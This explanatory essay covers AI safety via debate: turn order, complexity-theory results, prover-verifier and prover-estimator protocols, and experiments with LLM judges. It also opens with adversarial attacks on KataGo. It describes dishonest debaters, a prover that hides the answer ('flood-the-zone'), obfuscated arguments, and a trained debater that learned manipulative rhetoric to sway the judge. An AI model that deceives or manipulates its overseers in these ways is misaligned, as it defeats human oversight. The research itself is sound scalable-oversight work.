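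Retraining did help, since neither attacker won as often as the original attacker had against a version of KataGo without this training. The paper suggests it may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But KataGo had learned to defend against the stored examples better than against the basic idea behind them, which the new attacks reused with differently shaped groups. The researchers say people can easily handle these positions.

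The order of commitment can't explain these defeats, because Go has no duality gap. It is a finite game in which both players see the whole board, so perfect play needs no randomness, and a perfect player could publish its strategy without losing anything. If the players take each colour equally often and there are no draws, a perfect player wins at least half its games against anyone, because one of the colours has a winning strategy. On those assumptions, the attacker's 65% win rate against the December version means its exploitability was at least 0.15, and the 56% win rate against the May version means its exploitability was at least 0.06.

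## Does it matter who speaks first in a debate between AI systems?

A weak Go player can find out whether an opening move is sound by watching two strong programs play on from it and counting the score. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed judging difficult answers in the same way. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers train both systems to win. After training, people can use a system's answers without running debates.

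The proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this claim as a question for experiments. Suppose two debaters are arguing about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the one line of argument that two capable opponents chose to pursue, rather than weigh every fact about both places. In a first experiment, the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy was 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels, up from 59.4%.

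### Turns as "there exists" and "for all"

To study what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a fast program H. It reads the question q and the statements, and outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. If only Alice speaks, she wins when there exists a statement x that H accepts. If Bob replies with y, she wins when there exists an x such that H accepts for all y, or in other words when

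max over x of min over y of H(q, x, y) = 1.

If Bob has the right answer, he is the defender and his loss is H, so the debate's value is a max-min value, with Alice, the attacker, speaking first. If Alice has the right answer, she is the defender, her loss is 1 − H, and she still has to speak first. Each further turn adds another quantifier, either "there exists" (∃) or "for all" (∀).

| Statements | Alice wins if | Questions the judge can settle |
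|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One | ∃x: H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Two | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1 | Sigma-2 |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … : H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

P contains the questions a program can answer in polynomial time. NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the questions a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

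Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must say how many lie in each half. The true counts are 4 and 2, so at least one of hers is wrong. If she says 4 and 3, her opponent Bob picks the second half, she gives counts for each half of that range, and they repeat the process. After four splits they disagree about a single number, perhaps 15, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers would need 100 splits.

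Bob has to hear each split before he picks a half. If he had to pick in advance and chose the second half, Alice could say 5 and 2, and the half he picked would contain no error.

Irving and colleagues call the comparison with PSPACE an analogy. It assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Their theorem also uses a judge chosen to suit the problem, whereas a developer must work with the people available. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the honest debater may have to simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even if the dishonest debater can use exponentially many.

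### Speaking in turn and speaking at once

Suppose a committee can meet on Monday or Tuesday. The chair is busy on Monday and the treasurer on Tuesday, so no day suits both, but Alice claims that one does. She names a day, then Bob names a member, and the judge checks only that member's diary entry for that day. Alice wins if the member is free.

| Order | Best play | Bob's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
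| Alice speaks first | Bob names whoever is busy that day | 0 |
| Both speak at once | Each picks at random | 1/2 |
| Bob speaks first | Alice names a day when that member is free | 1 |

Bob knows the truth in every row and the judge makes no mistakes, but Bob is certain to win only if he hears Alice's statement before making his own.

These rows describe three different games. In each, neither side is at a disadvantage if it commits to a policy first, provided it can randomise and keep the random choices secret. For example, when Alice speaks first, Bob can publish the rule "name whoever is busy that day" and still win. Committing first is also no disadvantage in Go, or in any debate where both sides hear everything. However, Irving and colleagues note that a model's limited capacity can make such a game behave like one with hidden information. A network that can't represent the whole rule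 may therefore be at a disadvantage if it commits first.

When Alice speaks first, two statements can settle the questions in Sigma-2. When Bob does, they can settle those in a mirror-image class, Pi-2. The matching class for simultaneous statements is S2, which *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) describes in terms of statements that nobody can refute. If the answer is yes, Alice has a single statement that wins whatever Bob says. If it is no, Bob has one that wins whatever Alice says:

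yes: ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1; no: ∃y ∀x: H(q, x, y) = 0.

Bob has no such statement in the committee example. If there were also a secretary who was busy on both days, Bob could name the secretary and win no matter who spoke first.

*Consequences of Polylogarithmic Membership Comparability for SAT* (2026) includes a short proof that S2 lies inside both Sigma-2 and Pi-2. Suppose Alice speaks first. If the answer is yes, she has a winning statement by the definition of S2. If the answer is no, Bob has a statement that defeats everything she could say, so she has no winning statement. The same argument works with the roles reversed. A judge can therefore settle an S2 question whoever speaks first.

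Debaters can settle some useful questions by speaking at the same time. For example, suppose the question is whether the best holiday destination is in Asia, and the judge can correctly rank any two destinations. Alice names the best place in Asia, Bob names the best place elsewhere, and the judge picks the better of the two.

S2 probably does not contain all of Sigma-2. S2 treats "yes" and "no" answers alike, so if it did, Sigma-2 and Pi-2 would be the same class, and adding any fixed number of turns to a two-turn debate would not let a judge settle more questions. Complexity theorists generally expect the two classes to differ.

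Bob could make up for speaking before Alice with a longer statement that answers each attack she might make, such as "the chair if you say Monday, the treasurer if you say Tuesday". This is a policy written out as a table. It needs only two entries here, but it might need 2¹⁰⁰ if Alice's statement could be any string of 100 bits.

### What a judge can learn from simultaneous statements

A simultaneous debate is a zero-sum game with a payoff table far too large to write out, although a short program can calculate any entry. In *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that when both sides may randomise, estimating the value of such a game to within a fixed margin is exactly as hard as the hardest problems in a version of the class S2 where the value is guaranteed not to be too close to the threshold.

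The proof relies on the result about small mixtures that Głuch and colleagues also used, from Lipton and Young's *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*. In the version that Fortnow and colleagues use, drawing evenly from a list of

ln n / (2ε²)

statements comes within ε of the value if each side has n statements to choose from. For n = 2¹⁰⁰ and ε = 0.1, this is about 3,466.

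Suppose the judge knows that Alice's chance of winning under best play is either at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. Each side submits its list, and the judge averages H over all of the roughly 12 million pairs of statements. If Alice's chance is at least 0.7, she has a list that keeps the average at 0.6 or more whatever Bob submits. If it is at most 0.3, Bob has a list that keeps the average at 0.4 or less whatever Alice submits. Each list works against any opposing list, so it doesn't matter who submits first.

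A fixed margin isn't always enough. Suppose there are 1,000 possible days and 1,000 members, each busy on a different day. No day suits everyone, but if both debaters speak at once, Bob has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming the member who is busy on the day his opponent picks. If some day did suit everyone, his chance would be zero. The judge would have to tell 0.001 from 0, and with 2¹⁰⁰ days and members the difference would be far too small to detect.

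An estimate correct to within some factor would separate the two cases, because no factor turns 0 into 0.001. Fortnow and colleagues prove that such an estimate can be computed in PSPACE, but not in S2 unless Sigma-2 and Pi-2 coincide. This is because, as the committee example shows, the estimate would answer any question of the form "does there exist an x that works for all y?", and these are the questions in Sigma-2.

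Debate can also be powerful when the debaters don't hear each other, if the judge tosses coins and asks each of them private questions. *Parallel approximation of min-max problems* (2010) defines debates like this, in which the judge exchanges messages with both sides in parallel. According to *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010), Feige and Kilian proved that one question to each side and one answer from each let the judge decide every problem in PSPACE, and that many rounds are enough for every problem solvable in exponential time. So a judge who asks unpredictable questions can learn as much from one round of simultaneous answers as from a long open debate.

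### When the judge has to learn too

So far the judge has been fixed. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train the judge, called the verifier, together with a single debater, the prover. The prover always argues for "yes", and the verifier is trained to answer correctly. This game isn't zero-sum, because when the right answer is "yes", both are rewarded if the verifier gives it.

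Anil and colleagues want a protocol that is *complete*, meaning that some prover can convince the verifier whenever the answer is yes, and *sound*, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier when the answer is no. Whether equilibrium guarantees both properties depends on which player chooses a strategy first and on when the players learn the question.

| Who commits first | Question revealed | Equilibrium | What can go wrong |
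|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | After the verifier commits | Always complete and sound | Nothing |
| Both at once | After both commit | May be complete and sound | Each ignores the other |
| Prover | After both commit | Offers no guarantee | The prover hides the answer |
| Either, or both at once | Before the verifier commits | Offers no guarantee | The verifier never learns to check |

One test problem makes the differences easy to see. The prover sees a bit, 0 or 1, and sends a token, which must be either that bit or a blank. The verifier sees the token and guesses the bit.

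If the verifier commits first, it can announce that it will answer "yes" only when it sees a 1. The prover's best response is to send a 1 whenever it can, so the verifier is always right. This is true in every equilibrium, because a verifier that was sometimes wrong would gain by switching to this rule.

If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send blanks every time. The verifier will learn what each token means, so whatever the prover does, the verifier's average probability of "yes" will match the true share of 1s, here one half. The prover's loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. This function is convex, so varying the probability around the same average raises the average loss. With blanks, the verifier outputs 0.5 and the prover's loss is 0.69. If the tokens revealed the bit and the verifier output 0.99 or 0.01, the average loss would be 2.31. Anil and colleagues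 call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much misinformation that people can't tell what is true.

If the prover and verifier commit to their strategies at the same time, the good protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so is one in which the prover sends blanks and the verifier ignores every token, because neither gains by changing its strategy alone. If the verifier knows the question before it commits, it can pick a rule that always outputs the right answer to that question, without learning to check anything.

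The verifier does best here by going first, although going first never helps in a zero-sum game. Committing to a strict standard of proof gives the prover a reason to meet it.

Anil and colleagues updated the two networks alternately, then tested the verifier as if it had committed first, by freezing it and optimising either the prover or the messages themselves to fool it. On the token problem, the verifier accepted every true case and no false ones. On a second task, it had to identify the colour of a small cross in an image by looking only where the prover pointed, and it made almost no mistakes. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false case in both tasks. (The paper labels the share of false cases rejected "precision" in its tables and "specificity" in its captions, but only specificity fits the numbers.) Both tasks are toy problems in which a complete and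 sound rule was known to exist.

### Arguments too tangled to check

In the prime-counting debate, Bob had to know which half contained the error, but even a capable debater may not know this. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but no known fast method finds the factors. Alice splits the possible divisors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. One of these claims is false, but Bob can only guess which. If Alice splits the range he picks into ten smaller ones, then splits his next pick the same way, Bob finds the error in about one in 1,000 debates. This difficulty is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it appeared in experiments with human debaters before researchers developed a theory of it.

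*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has Bob estimate how likely each claim is to be true, instead of looking for the error.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into smaller ones.
3. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false among the smaller claims.
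4. A trusted program draws one combination at random using these probabilities and works out what it implies for the larger claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 5 with Bob's probability for it.
6. At the last level, human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

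In the example with ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim is then true with probability 0.9. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her expected gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The debater who built the argument can gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the error is, so the burden has shifted to her.

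This is a problem for an honest Alice, because Bob can undermine a correct argument by doubting each step slightly too much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need a *stability* condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each smaller claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

A chain of 60 steps that must all be true has ρ = 60, because any one error breaks the chain and the errors could be arranged so that no two occur together. A majority of studies is much less sensitive to errors. If 40 of 60 studies say that a drug works, ten of those 40 have to be wrong before the majority is lost. If each study is wrong with probability ε, then on average 40ε of the 40 are wrong, so the probability that at least ten are wrong is at most 40ε/10 = 4ε, and ρ is 4.

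An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional rather than overall probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects the definition and the theorem.

With d levels of claims after the first, an honest Alice who knows the answer to every claim in a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. For ρ = 4 and d = 2, this is 1/64. If Alice is right only half the time, some Bob can limit her expected payoff to about half that, plus a small error η that he can reduce with more computation. This limit doesn't require a stable argument, so instability can make the protocol reject a true answer but doesn't help Alice win with a false one. Long mathematical proofs may be unstable, and the paper suggests having a computer verify them separately.

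### Who commits first in prover-estimator debate

The two guarantees assume different orders of commitment for the honest side:

- there exists an honest Alice who does well against every Bob,
- for every Alice, there exists a Bob who stops her profiting from false answers.

An honest Alice can therefore commit first, but an honest Bob has to reply to a particular Alice, so a Bob whose weights are frozen has no guarantee against a new Alice who trains to beat him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training that converges to a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader. They prove that in any such equilibrium, even an approximate one, Alice answers all but a small share of questions correctly, provided that almost all of them have a stable argument she can follow. This order suits the intended use because people will rely on Alice's answers after training and won't need Bob.

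Bob has to go second because the proof builds him from Alice's strategy. He starts with equal probabilities for everything, and whenever Alice's strategy could distinguish his estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts them to remove the difference. The resulting program runs Alice's strategy many times, so Bob needs more computation than she does. The extra computation grows steeply with q, the number of smaller claims at each level, through a factor of q × 2^(3q). This factor is 128 for two claims and more than ten billion for ten.

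Nobody could carry out this construction, because each adjustment requires knowing the true answers. The theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would find him.

### Does the last word help in practice?

In a debate with a fixed number of turns, the last speaker can attack the opponent's final argument without facing a reply. Khan, Hughes and colleagues avoided this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) by having both debaters write each round at the same time. The debaters could read a science-fiction story, while the judge saw only their arguments and quotations from it. Language-model judges answered 76% of questions about the story correctly and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any help.

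Even when debaters write at the same time, one argument has to appear above the other on the page. Khan and colleagues found that language-model judges favoured one position on the page, so they had the judges assess every debate twice, with the debaters swapped. This stops the preference from helping either side on average, but doesn't remove it. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in a verdict that it reversed after the swap.

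In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared simultaneous and alternating turns on nine tasks, including reading, mathematics, logic and questions about images, with four language models as judges. They found no significant difference between the two, and concluded that the last speaker's advantage is unimportant. Judges also did not become significantly more accurate when the researchers ran a fresh debate in each order. Many judges still preferred one position, and Kenton and colleagues recommend assigning positions at random instead of running every debate twice.

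Average accuracy is a poor test of whether speaking last is an advantage. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the honest debater speaks last and 60% of the time when the honest debater speaks first. If the two orders are equally common, the judge's average accuracy is 70%, the same as for a judge who is right 70% of the time in either order.

In an alternating debate, each statement responds to the ones before it, so changing who speaks first produces a new conversation. Swapping two finished arguments on the page changes only where they appear. *When Order Matters* (2026) makes this distinction and studies the bias towards first speakers in discussions between language models by running each discussion in mirrored orders with the same models, questions and rules. Khan and colleagues swapped finished arguments to correct for position on the page, which was enough because neither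 debater had seen the other's argument from the same round. Alternating debates need fresh runs in each order, like those of Kenton and colleagues.

The effect of speaking first may fade in a longer exchange. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. The early rounds leaned towards whichever partisan spoke first, but by the closing remarks the agents' attitudes were mostly the same in every order. The debates were about political opinions, so there was no correct answer for a judge to find.

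Order still affects other judges' final verdicts. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), language models decided legal disputes after reading arguments from both parties. Eight of the judge models significantly favoured one position in the order. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments also changed results in ways that such a fixed preference can't explain. Averaging over both orders can cancel a fixed preference, but when the two verdicts on a case conflict, the developer still doesn't know which is right.

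A rebuttal gives the first speaker the last word. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate with and without rebuttals on code and logic problems, where one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. Debate helped the judge in three of five model pairings, compared with hearing from a single adviser. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. The critique helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

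The theory assumes that debaters are trained to win, but none of these experiments trained them that way. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) did, using a language model's verdicts as the reward. It compared three formats: Alice alone, Alice then Bob, and Alice, Bob and Alice again. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, Alice's second turn showed no advantage. With a weakened judge that Bob could easily sway, her second turn helped the judge stay accurate during training and raised the accuracy of her answers almost to the level reached with the standard judge in the two-turn format. The third format also contains more argument, so the gain may not come only from Alice speaking last. Alice also learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob in her rebuttals, which was not what the researchers had hoped for.
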